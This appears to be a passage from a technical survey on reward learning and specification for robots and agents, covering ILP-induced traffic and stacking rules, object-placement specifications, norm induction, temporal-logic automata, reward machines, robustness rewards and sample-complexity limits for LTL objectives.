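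Work on learning rewards over objects has continued in robotics, often with learned numerical functions in place of formulas. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a robot that learns from a person's corrections, which can be a push to the robot's arm or a change to the scene. For each object o, the system computes a list rₒ with the position of the robot's hand relative to the object, the object's type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. A learned function g scores each list, and the scores are combined into one feature:

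φ = softplus( τ log Σₒ exp( g(rₒ) / τ ) )

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, and softplus smoothly keeps the result positive. The feature is high when at least one object has a high score, so it is a graded version of "there exists". It accepts any number of objects, and their order does not affect its value. Only relative positions matter, so moving a cup left has the same effect as moving the hand right, and the system can learn from either correction.

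A function that accepts any number of objects can still depend on how many there are. If n objects all have the score g, the smooth maximum is g + τ log n. The experiments use τ = 0.5, so going from five such objects to fifteen adds about 0.55 before softplus and a final rescaling to [0, 1]. The effect is small when one object scores far above the rest. With many similar objects, it resembles the problem with the clear blocks. Training scenes of different sizes would be a sensible check here too.

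Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) address the same type of error in *GIFT*. They observe that rewards learned from demonstrations often pick up accidental regularities in the training data and then fail in new environments. They give a language model examples of preferred and non-preferred behaviour and have it infer what the person intended. When the robot meets a new state, the system matches it to a training state that is equivalent given that intent and reuses that state's reward. In four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, this worked better than matching by visual or semantic similarity. Munzer and colleagues needed new demonstrations to tell "all blocks clear" from "four blocks clear", while Amin and colleagues rely on the language model's background knowledge to make such distinctions. This requires fewer demonstrations, but a wrong guess about the intent would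 carry over to every new state that the system matches using that guess.

Two other recent systems learn from recordings of real or simulated manipulation. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns symbolic reward functions from as few as five demonstrations, without further interaction with the environment. In three experiments on real robots, the same reward worked without retraining when the objects, their positions or the camera angle changed. *GORDON* (2026) learns from videos with no record of the robot's actions. It represents each scene as a graph of objects and relations, masks the robot's own motion, and learns a reward that tracks progress through the stages of a task. On short tasks, this reward led to better policies than pixel-based rewards or earlier object-based rewards.

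## Learning the rules a demonstrator obeys

A reward tree gives a number to every state and action. Much behaviour can be described more simply as pursuing a goal while obeying a few rules, like a driver who crosses town but stops at red lights. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) argues that a simple reward plus a set of hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly. If a program can write those constraints as first-order rules, they carry over to new objects, and a person can read them one at a time.

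### Inducing a rule from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that searches for sets of logical rules. TILDE, which grew the trees in relational CSI, is an ILP algorithm. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines an ILP task by three sets: background knowledge B, positive examples and negative examples. The learner looks for a set of rules H that, together with B, implies as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. A language bias limits which predicates and variables a rule may contain, because without one the number of candidate rules is infinite.

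The same scheme works for prohibitions. Each rule then lists conditions that must never all hold at once, and H must allow every positive example and rule out every negative one.

One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and three disks, numbered from 0 (the largest) to 2 (the smallest). The background knowledge defines on(X, Y) as true when disk X is somewhere above disk Y on the same peg. The language bias allows on(X, Y) and size comparisons between X and Y. In this example, the learner has one permitted scene, with disk 2 on disk 1 on disk 0, and one forbidden scene, with disk 1 on disk 2 and disk 0 on another peg.

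| Candidate rule | Permitted scene | Forbidden scene | Fits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disk on any other disk | ruled out | ruled out | no |
| No disk on a larger disk | ruled out | still possible | no |
| No disk on a smaller disk | still possible | ruled out | yes |
| No disk on itself | still possible | still possible | no |

The third rule also forbids putting disk 0 on disk 1, which neither scene shows. The rule generalises because the language bias allows variables for disks but not names for particular disks. If names were allowed, "disk 1 may not lie on disk 2" would fit the two scenes equally well. Because generalisation depends on the bias in this way, ILP can learn from very few examples, and Cropper and Dumančić call choosing the bias a major challenge.

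### Where the forbidden examples come from

Recorded behaviour mostly shows what is allowed, because violations are rare and may be dangerous to collect. Without negative examples, an empty set of rules fits the data perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) addresses this problem by alternating ILP with Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference.

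That inference builds on the maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator. A constraint sets the probability of every trajectory that breaks it to zero and makes the rest more probable. If an agent unaware of the constraint would break it with probability m, adding the constraint makes each demonstration 1/(1 − m) times as likely. With m = 0.2, ten demonstrations together become about nine times as likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

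Each round of the combined method has four steps:

1. The program computes how an agent would behave if it knew the goal and only the rules found so far. The reward is 1 for reaching a state in which a demonstration ended and 0 otherwise.
2. Among the state–action pairs that appear in no demonstration, it picks the one this agent would use most often and adds it to a list of forbidden pairs.
3. An ILP system called ILASP takes the demonstrated pairs as positive examples and the forbidden pairs as negative examples, and returns a set of rules.
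4. The program works out every state–action pair that the rules forbid and removes those actions before the next round.

In the first round on the Tower of Hanoi, the uninformed agent moves disk 2 to the middle peg, puts disk 1 on top of it and moves disk 0 to the right-hand peg. This produces the forbidden scene from the table. ILASP then returns a single rule that forbids larger disks on smaller ones, which also covers all the other illegal stacks.

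### Junctions

The other tests used two road junctions in the traffic simulator SUMO. Baert and colleagues present the method as a way to learn social norms from human trajectories, but in these tests SUMO's own control algorithms drove the cars. Baert's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025), includes the study and prints the rules in full.

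At the junction where cars from the right have priority, the program found seven rules. Five keep the car on the road, one forbids driving west, and the last requires the car to stand still when another car is on the right. At the junction with traffic lights, it found thirteen rules. Nine keep the car on the road, and four make it stop at a red light, one for each approach.

These rules are less general than the one for the Tower of Hanoi. "Never drive west" is correct on a map with no westbound roads but wrong on most others. A person would state the red-light rule once for all directions of approach, but the language bias required the predicates for driving and for waiting at a junction to name a compass direction.

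Baert and colleagues then removed the forbidden actions and trained Q-learning agents at the same junctions. The table gives the measured probability that an agent broke at least one traffic rule.

| Agent | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Priority, during training | Priority, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned constraints | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.0043 |
| Constraint inference without ILP | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.0036 |
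| Induced rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle and bottom rows had the same number of rounds, so most of the benefit comes from generalising single forbidden pairs into rules. The zeros depend on how good the rules are, because an agent cannot take an action that the program has removed, and here the rules covered everything that mattered.

The rules also helped on a larger map that contained both kinds of junction, once "on the road" and "before the junction" had been redefined for it. An agent without the rules broke one with probability 0.22 during training, compared with 0.018 for an agent with only the traffic-light rules, 0.004 for one with only the priority rules and 0 for one with both. The agents with only one set of rules also made no violations after training, partly because the reward function subtracted 10 from every agent's reward for each violation. An agent that had never received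 the red-light rule could therefore still learn it by trial and error.

With few demonstrations, the light may have been green whenever a car arrived, and the method can then learn a rule that forbids cars from being in front of a red light at all. Because the method treats every demonstrated action as permitted, one recorded driver who runs a red light prevents any rule from forbidding that action in that state. The method also has to enumerate all states, and a person has to write the background knowledge and the language bias. Computing the rules took so long that the faster training saved no time overall. In a later chapter, Baert replaced ILP with decision trees that enclose the demonstrated states in boxes, which made it possible to handle highway driving. The result is still a logical formula, but one about numerical thresholds.

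### Rules built on other rules

More recent work still uses ILP but divides the problem into smaller parts. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) have a simulated robot build towers with stone at the bottom, then brick, glass and wood. Their system first learns which material belongs at each level, then what counts as a tower, then where towers may stand. It adds each result to the background knowledge before learning the next.

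The learned definition of a tower is recursive. A tower starting at level Z is a block that belongs at Z, either alone or with a tower starting at the next level on top of it. The training towers had two or three blocks, but the definition also covers the four-block tower in the test once someone supplies the fact that wood belongs at level four. A reward that counted blocks would have failed there, as the unstack reward based on clear blocks did.

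The system needed 243 labelled examples on average to learn all three definitions correctly, or 77 when Borys and Stepanova picked the examples by hand. Unlike Baert and colleagues, they gave the learner negative examples directly, such as a stone block on top of a glass one. They also generated all the data from a known set of rules and chose the predicates, the order of learning and the language bias. The experiment therefore shows that the search works when a person has prepared it well.

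Two other papers from 2026 extract rules about what an agent does rather than what it may not do. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) turns demonstrations into condition–action rules and replaces the objects in them with variables. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses ILP to describe a trained agent's policy.

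### Arranging objects in a box

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) presents a learner that infers the rules a person follows when packing a box. Each demonstration is only the finished arrangement, without the moves that led to it.

The rules use two relations between classes of rectangular objects, each with a compass direction:

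- DR_N(A, B): every object of class A lies entirely to the north of every object of class B.
- EC_N(A, B): every object of class A touches some object of class B on its north side.

The first contains two "for all" quantifiers, and the second contains "for all" followed by "there exists", so both apply to any number of objects. Formulas combine the two with "and", "or" and "not".

The program first lists every "or" combination, up to a maximum length, that is true of all the demonstrations, leaving out any that a formula already on the list implies. It then discards formulas that could easily be true by accident. To identify these, it scatters the same objects at random 100 times and measures the fraction q of objects that satisfy each formula. If the demonstrations contain n relevant objects, the program estimates the probability that all of them satisfy the formula by accident as qⁿ, and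 keeps the formula if this is below 0.05.

With three blue objects in each of eight demonstrations, n is 24, and a formula passes even if q is 0.88. The calculation also treats the objects as independent. Suppose there are two blue objects and the formula requires each to touch another blue one. If they touch in a tenth of random scenes, the true probability that both satisfy the formula by chance is 0.1, but the calculation gives 0.01. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic and defend the assumption by citing their study's results.

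The study's 35 participants each saw eight arrangements of red, green and blue objects that followed twelve rules, and then made eight arrangements with the same patterns. They described the patterns in ordinary language and, after an introduction to the formal relations, wrote a formula. The table shows how many participants conveyed their rules in each form.

| Rules (three of each kind) | Inferred from arrangements | Ordinary language | Participant's formula |
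|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the colours | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Each object touches one of its own colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Each object sits in a corner made by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Objects are inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

Most participants put the objects inside the box, but almost none mentioned that the objects go there. This is the study's strongest evidence for learning from demonstrations, since people tend to leave out what seems obvious. The low scores for written formulas are weaker evidence, because the participants had only just been introduced to the language.

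Participants also judged two new computer-made arrangements, one based on the inferred formula and one on their own. They agreed that the first matched their patterns and disagreed that the second did. The table does not show how many unintended rules the program inferred. A formula could contain all twelve intended rules and several accidental ones and still score 100%.

A template restricted the form of the formulas, so the search checked only about 49,000 of them and took 4.5 seconds on average. With a looser template, it checked about 470,000 in 61 seconds and gave identical results. Cuellar and colleagues expect that exhaustive search may become intractable with many more classes of object.

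### Combining rules and weighing them

Baert and colleagues combined the rules from two junctions by putting them in one list. Numerical rewards are harder to combine because an optimal expert's behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward. Anyone who adds two learned rewards therefore has to choose how to scale them relative to each other.

A list of rules has no such units, so it also cannot settle a conflict. If four cars reach a four-way junction at the same moment, one at each entrance, each has another car on its right, so the learned priority rule makes all four wait forever. With a numerical reward, the penalty for waiting could eventually outweigh the penalty for going first.

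Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from a similar case, a driver deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. They learn soft constraints, which an agent may violate for a penalty. Unlike hard rules, these penalties must be weighted against the task reward. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that every choice of weights leads to a different optimal policy, and that tuning the weights is slow because the task and the norms often conflict. In the slip example with two bad states, no penalty worked once a slip was likely enough. Hard rules suit norms that should hold whatever the goal, provided some legal action is always available.

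### Rules that nobody had reason to break

Baert and colleagues compare the demonstrator with an agent that does not know the rules, and Cuellar and colleagues compare an arrangement with random ones. Both methods infer a rule from the difference it made to what was demonstrated. If a street is closed to traffic but lies on nobody's route, drivers behave as they would if it were open. The uninformed agent in Baert's loop would not use the street either, so the program never forbids it. A robot with a new destination may then drive down the closed street.

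The opposite mistake is to infer a prohibition when people had no occasion to do something. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, measured how common this is in a simulated apple orchard. A learner watched three agents that followed five norms, and updated its belief in each of 68 candidate norms written in first-order logic. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. When the agents followed a single norm, only 6% of the norms it believed in were real.

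One of the false norms forbade moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and nobody broke the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such norms "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Precision was also low because the learner judged overlapping norms separately and often accepted several versions of the same one.

Punishment would help separate the two cases. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting prohibitions without enforcement among its research questions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in the easier setting where enforcement is visible. The model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden norm, such as a forbidden exit, and anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross. The best model tested, Claude Opus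 5, later completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when told the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned it.

The models' beliefs improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief after seeing 173 moves break the supposed rule without punishment, and dropped it only after being punished for a move of its own. Those unpunished moves were strong evidence because each showed that an action was allowed. Baert's program treats every demonstrated action as permitted, so it would have used this evidence at once but learned nothing from the red crosses.

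## How a temporal formula becomes a reward

A program can check a rule such as "stop at a red light" in a single state, but a temporal formula is true or false of a whole trace. Planning and reinforcement learning algorithms require a reward at every step, and that reward can depend only on the current state and action. The usual solution is to translate the formula into a finite automaton that tracks progress through the task and add the automaton's current node to the state.

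### One formula, four nodes

Suppose a robot on a grid has to get a key, then reach a door, and never touch lava. The propositions key, door and lava are each true when the robot is on a tile of that kind. The task is then

eventually (key ∧ eventually door) ∧ always ¬lava

This formula lets the robot pass the door on its way to the key. To forbid that, a designer would add "¬door until key", the kind of clause Tumova and colleagues use for sequences.

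*On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) builds the automaton by formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step so that it covers only the rest of the trace. "Always ¬lava" stays the same on a safe tile and becomes false on lava. "Eventually door" stays the same until the robot reaches the door, then becomes true and drops out of the formula. When the robot steps on the key, the first half of the formula shrinks to "eventually door". Logically equivalent formulas share a node, so this task needs only four. Each cell in the last four columns gives the next node and the reward.

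| Node | Formula for the rest of the trace | Key tile | Door tile | Lava tile | Plain tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key | the whole formula | has key, 0 | no key, 0 | failed, 0 | no key, 0 |
| has key | eventually door ∧ always ¬lava | has key, 0 | done, 1 | failed, 0 | has key, 0 |
| done | always ¬lava | end | end | end | end |
| failed | false | end | end | end | end |

A trace that stops in "done" satisfies the formula, because no steps remain that could violate "always ¬lava". A trace that stops in "has key" does not, because the robot never reached the door. The table is also based on the episode ending at the door. If the episode continued, the robot could still step in lava and make the formula false, so the reward could not be given until the last step.

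In the worst case, the automaton has far more than four nodes. The standard translation, described in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), first turns a formula of length n into an alternating automaton of about the same size. It then applies a subset construction twice, each time making a node for every set of nodes in the previous automaton. The number of nodes can therefore grow from n to 2ⁿ and then to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

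The condition "p was true at the tenth step from the end" illustrates this growth. The trace could end at any step, so the automaton has to store the value of p for each of the last ten steps, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes. Robot tasks rarely look like this, and *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the automata are often quite small in practice.

Formulas with only past operators avoid one of the two exponential blow-ups. The next label and the current truth values of the temporal subformulas determine their truth values at the next step, so the automaton needs at most one node per combination of values. The drying rule from the coloured grid has three temporal subformulas ("once blue", "¬blue since brown" and the outer "historically"), so eight nodes are enough.

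Formulas over infinite traces, such as "always eventually charger", need automata that check which nodes the run visits infinitely often. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates such formulas from a normal form into combinations of finite-trace formulas. Finite-trace tools can then build and shrink the automata for the parts. The worst case is still doubly exponential.

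### The product MDP

The product MDP has a state (s, u) for each pair of an environment state s and an automaton node u. If δ is the automaton's transition function and L the labelling function, the transition probabilities are

T′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The environment still moves at random, but the automaton follows deterministically, so the agent can always work out the current node from the labels it has seen. The reward depends only on the current pair and the next one, so it is Markovian again.

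On a grid of 25 tiles with one key, one door and two lava tiles, the product has 25 × 4 = 100 states. The robot can reach at most 47 of them. It can be on 22 tiles without the key (all except the key tile and the lava tiles) and on 22 with it (all except the door tile and the lava tiles). The other three states are the door tile in "done" and the two lava tiles in "failed". Any ordinary planner or reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this MDP.

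An agent whose state leaves out the node can learn a bad policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) describe a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. If the robot's state does not record earlier requests, it may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort the coffee takes.

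The expected total reward in the product equals the probability of satisfying the formula only when rewards are not discounted. Suppose the robot has the key and can choose between two routes to the door. One takes 6 steps beside the lava and succeeds 90% of the time, and the other takes 12 steps and always succeeds. The longer route is more likely to satisfy the formula. But with a discount of 0.95, the short route is worth about 0.9 × 0.95⁶ = 0.66 and the long one 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the robot takes the short route. A discount above 0.983 would reverse the choice here, but the threshold depends on the map.

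*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that, when the MDP is unknown, no general translation from "reach the target" into discounted rewards preserves optimal or even nearly optimal behaviour. The product MDP solves the problem of memory, but the designer still has to decide how to treat time.

### Reward machines

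The automaton for a formula only accepts or rejects. A reward machine is an automaton that can pay any amount on any transition. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and his coauthors introduced it in 2018 and later simplified the definition. In the version of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, a simple reward machine over a set of propositions P consists of

- a finite set of nodes U, with an initial node u₀
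- a finite set F of terminal nodes, which may be empty if the task never ends
- a transition function δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F, which takes the current node and the set of propositions that are true, and gives the next node
- a reward function δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ, which takes the same inputs and gives a number

In the full version, δᵣ assigns each node an ordinary reward function over states and actions, so the reward can also penalize energy use, for example. The original 2018 definition attached these functions to transitions instead of nodes. Any Markovian reward is a reward machine with one node.

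The table for the key-and-door task is already a simple reward machine, and a designer can change the numbers in it. An accept-or-reject formula gives 0 both to a robot that runs out of time and to one that ends up in lava, but a reward machine can give −1 for the lava. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its definition of a reward machine. The machine has one accepting node for success and one rejecting node for failures that the agent cannot undo, and an unfinished run stops in neither.

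Reward machines can also reward partial progress without encouraging the robot to repeat it. Suppose an ordinary reward function gives 0.1 each time the robot arrives at the key tile and 1 when it reaches the door, six steps away, with a discount of 0.95 per step. From the robot's first arrival at the key, going to the door is worth 0.1 + 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.84, but stepping off the key tile and back on forever is worth 1.03, so the robot never goes to the door. A reward machine gives the 0.1 only on the transition from "no key" to "has key", which happens once.

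Some machines have no equivalent LTL formula, such as a two-node machine that tracks whether someone has pressed a switch an even number of times. Others have one, but it may be enormous. For automata over infinite traces, *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a translation that can produce formulas of triply exponential length. A small machine can therefore be much easier to read than its formula.

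An agent that knows the machine can also learn faster. Toro Icarte and colleagues update the agent's estimates for every node after each real step, because the machine specifies the reward and next node that the same step would have produced from each one. If the robot reaches the door before it has the key, it earns nothing but still learns how to finish the task once it has the key. With tabular Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy.

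They also tried training a separate policy for each transition in the machine. These policies can learn quickly, but the combined result may be suboptimal because each policy finishes its own stage as fast as possible. With two keys on the grid, the robot would take the nearer one, even if taking the other would make the whole trip to the door shorter.

All of this assumes that someone has written the machine, although other methods infer one from observed policies.

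### Rewards for near misses

A reward of 1 or 0 for a whole trace gives a learner little guidance until it succeeds by chance. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, replaced it with a number called robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. Its magnitude is larger the further the trace is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. Their language, truncated LTL, replaces atomic propositions with numerical conditions of the form f(s) < c, whose robustness is c − f(s). "And" takes the minimum robustness of its parts and "or" the maximum, while "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum.

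For the condition "eventually s < 10" and the two states 11 and 5, the robustness is the larger of −1 and 5, which is 5. In the key-and-door task, suppose the robot must come within 0.5 metres of the key and the door, and stay more than 0.5 metres from the lava. Its closest distances are 0.1 metres to the key, 2 metres to the door and 0.9 metres to the lava. The three parts have robustness 0.4, −1.5 and 0.4, and the run's score is the lowest of these, −1.5. If the robot gets to 0.8 metres from the door instead, the score rises to −0.3, which marks this attempt as better for the learner.

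The minimum also discards every value except the smallest. A run that keeps 3 metres away from the lava but still stops 2 metres from the door scores −1.5, the same as before. Because the score depends on the whole trajectory, the agent receives it only at the end.

Li and colleagues tested robustness as a reward on two simulated tasks in which an arm with three joints had to reach goals and avoid obstacles. The arm learned faster and learned better policies than it did with hand-written rewards. However, they measured the quality of the policies by robustness, which their method optimises directly, so the comparison favours their method. They also trained a real robot to place toast.

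Robustness does not help when a proposition has no natural measure of distance. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a light that is either on or off. The robustness of "eventually light on" is −1 whether the robot just misses the switch or moves away from it.

Their system instead uses demonstrations and the automaton for guidance. It trains one model to propose short sequences of actions and another to predict which propositions will hold after the next change in the labels. When a person supplies a formula, the system builds the automaton and gives each node the value γᵈ, where d is the smallest number of transitions from that node to an accepting one. With γ = 0.9, the nodes "no key", "has key" and "done" have the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and "failed" has 0. The robot then carries out the proposed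 sequence with the highest expected value.

The demonstrations only have to show the individual behaviours, such as opening a drawer or flipping a switch. Ten propositions give 100,000 ordered instructions of five events, too many to demonstrate one by one. In simulation and on a real robot, the system carried out combinations it had not seen in training. It still needs a labelling function that detects the propositions correctly. It also looks ahead only to the next change in the labels, so it can choose a step that makes the rest of the task harder.

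### Operators that expire

In geometric LTL, a variant by Littman and colleagues, propositions are still either true or false, but each operator covers a window of time that closes at a random time. "Always g" succeeds if g holds until its window closes, and "eventually g" succeeds if g becomes true before its window closes.

Take "always g" with a 10% chance of closing at each step, and let ε be the chance that the agent leaves the good state at each step and cannot return. If x is the probability of success from the good state, then

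x = 0.1 + 0.9 (1 − ε) x, which gives x = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9ε)

The probability is 1 when ε = 0 and 0.99 when ε = 0.001, whereas plain LTL would give 0 when ε = 0.001. A small error in estimating ε therefore has only a small effect.

Littman and colleagues build a small "specification MDP" for each formula. It works like the automaton, except that its transitions are random because windows close at random times. They then combine it with the environment to form a product, as before.

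The random windows also bring back the problem with discounting. Suppose the robot has the key and must satisfy "¬lava until door", and the window has a 5% chance of closing at each step. The chance that the window is still open is multiplied by 0.95 at each step, just as a discounted reward would be. The robot again prefers the 6-step route beside the lava to the safe 12-step one. "Always ¬lava" also weakens, because it no longer applies once the window has closed. A designer can lower the chance of closing, but then the agent needs more precise estimates. Geometric LTL makes learning possible by changing the task slightly, and the effect of that change depends on the environment.

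### What more memory makes possible

The rewards that failed in the slip example assign one number to every bad state. For some tasks, every Markovian reward fails, even one written for a specific map. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

Markovian rewards cannot express every task. Suppose an agent visits two states whatever it does, and chooses action 1 or 2 in each. The acceptable policies are those that use each action exactly once. A reward that makes both of these policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state. But then using either action twice is also optimal, so no Markovian reward can separate the acceptable policies from the others. For a similar reason, none can express "always move in the same direction" on a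 grid.

A reward machine can express this second task with six nodes: a start node, one for each direction and one for failure. It records the direction of the first move and rewards the agent for each step until the agent changes direction.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a Markovian reward exists for a given task and environment, and finds one if it does. They then sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward, and the share of sets that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

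Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. An IRL method could then find a correct reward in every training environment and still have no single reward to transfer to a new one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

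Finite automata cannot count without a bound. For example, suppose a robot must deliver exactly as many cups as people have requested. An automaton with N nodes that reads N requests must have been in the same node after two different numbers of requests. It treats the two cases identically from then on, so it gives the wrong reward in at least one of them. A fixed maximum number of requests avoids the problem, since counting up to five requests takes only six nodes.

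*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to reward machines. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, on which the machine can store symbols and read them back in reverse order. That would suit a robot that unpacks any number of boxes and has to put them back in the opposite order. The latter paper also notes that two counters are enough to give an automaton the power of a Turing machine. Without a limit on the count or the stack, however, the product MDP has infinitely many states.

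### How much data a guarantee needs

Even when an automaton can express a task, an agent may be unable to tell whether it has learned that task. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) judge learning by the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the learner must come within ε of the best possible result with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on unknown transition probabilities.

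They prove that an LTL formula meets this standard in all environments exactly when it is finitary, which means that we can always tell whether it is true within some fixed number of steps. "Door within 20 steps" is finitary, but "eventually door" and "always ¬lava" are not.

The argument uses two MDPs. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. In all other cases the agent stays where it is. The second MDP is the same except that the two actions are swapped. An agent that always chooses the action leading to the goal eventually reaches it with probability 1, while an agent that always chooses the other action never reaches it.

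Until the agent leaves the waiting state, the two MDPs look the same, so it can only guess. The chance that it sees no exit in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two MDPs. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the agent therefore needs

½ (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this gives the following minimum numbers of samples:

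| Probability p | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |

The number has no upper limit as p approaches 0, and the agent does not know p. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary formula by showing that each has a trace whose verdict can still change after any number of steps. In experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for reliable results rose steeply as p fell.

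Fixing the length of traces removes the problem, but merely requiring them to be finite does not, because "eventually door" sets no limit on how long a trace may be. If the agent has only 100 steps and p is 0.0001, the right action reaches the goal about 1% of the time and the wrong one never does, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by only about one percentage point. Methods that learn from demonstrations of a fixed length are therefore less exposed to this problem, but they can guarantee success only within that length.

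Yang and colleagues list other ways to work around the result. An algorithm can report whatever accuracy it has reached, which may be no better than a guess. It can use prior knowledge, such as a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Or the designer can change the objective, as in geometric LTL.

More recent work instead gives up the guarantee of finding a good policy within a set time. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Le and colleagues that uses a reward machine with finite memory to translate LTL objectives into rewards averaged over an infinite run. An agent can then approach the optimum in the limit, but Palasamudram and colleagues object that the result does not show when good policies appear.

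In stage k, their own algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum. If the assumption is right, the stage fails with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. If the smallest real probability is 0.001, the assumption is right from stage 10 onwards. Only finitely many policies assign one fixed action to each state, so once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than the gap between the best and the next best, any such policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum is optimal. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so only finitely many stages fail.

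With probability 1, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. On standard benchmarks, it found optimal policies quickly. Yang's theorem still holds, because the finite stage depends on the unknown probabilities, and the agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage.

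## Inferring a temporal formula by maximum entropy

Once a designer has written a temporal formula, an automaton and a product MDP turn it into a usable reward. An observer who has only demonstrations must instead infer which formula the demonstrator was trying to satisfy. The demonstrations are not labeled as successes or failures, and a robot that slips can fail at a task it was plainly attempting.

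Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues adapted maximum-entropy IRL to inferring temporal formulas. Their reward has a single feature, which is 1 if the whole trace satisfies the candidate formula and 0 otherwise.

### Scoring a formula against chance

The score of a formula φ depends on two rates. The observed rate p is the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ. The random rate q is the probability that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy φ in the same environment and number of steps.

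The maximum-entropy probability of a trace ξ is

P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp( λ φ(ξ) ) / Z

where w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the trace, φ(ξ) is 1 or 0, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight λ has to be such that the satisfying traces have a total probability of p, because the demonstrator succeeded that often.

Since φ(ξ) has only two values, the exponential multiplies the probability of every satisfying trace by one factor and that of every violating trace by another. Under random actions, the satisfying traces have a total probability of q. Raising that total to p multiplies the probability of each satisfying trace by p/q and that of each violating trace by (1 − p)/(1 − q), so there is no need to compute λ or Z.

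With n demonstrations, of which pn satisfy the formula, the log likelihood compared with random actions is

n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ]

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. If all candidate formulas are equally probable beforehand, the probability of a formula given the demonstrations is proportional to exp(n · KL(p, q)).

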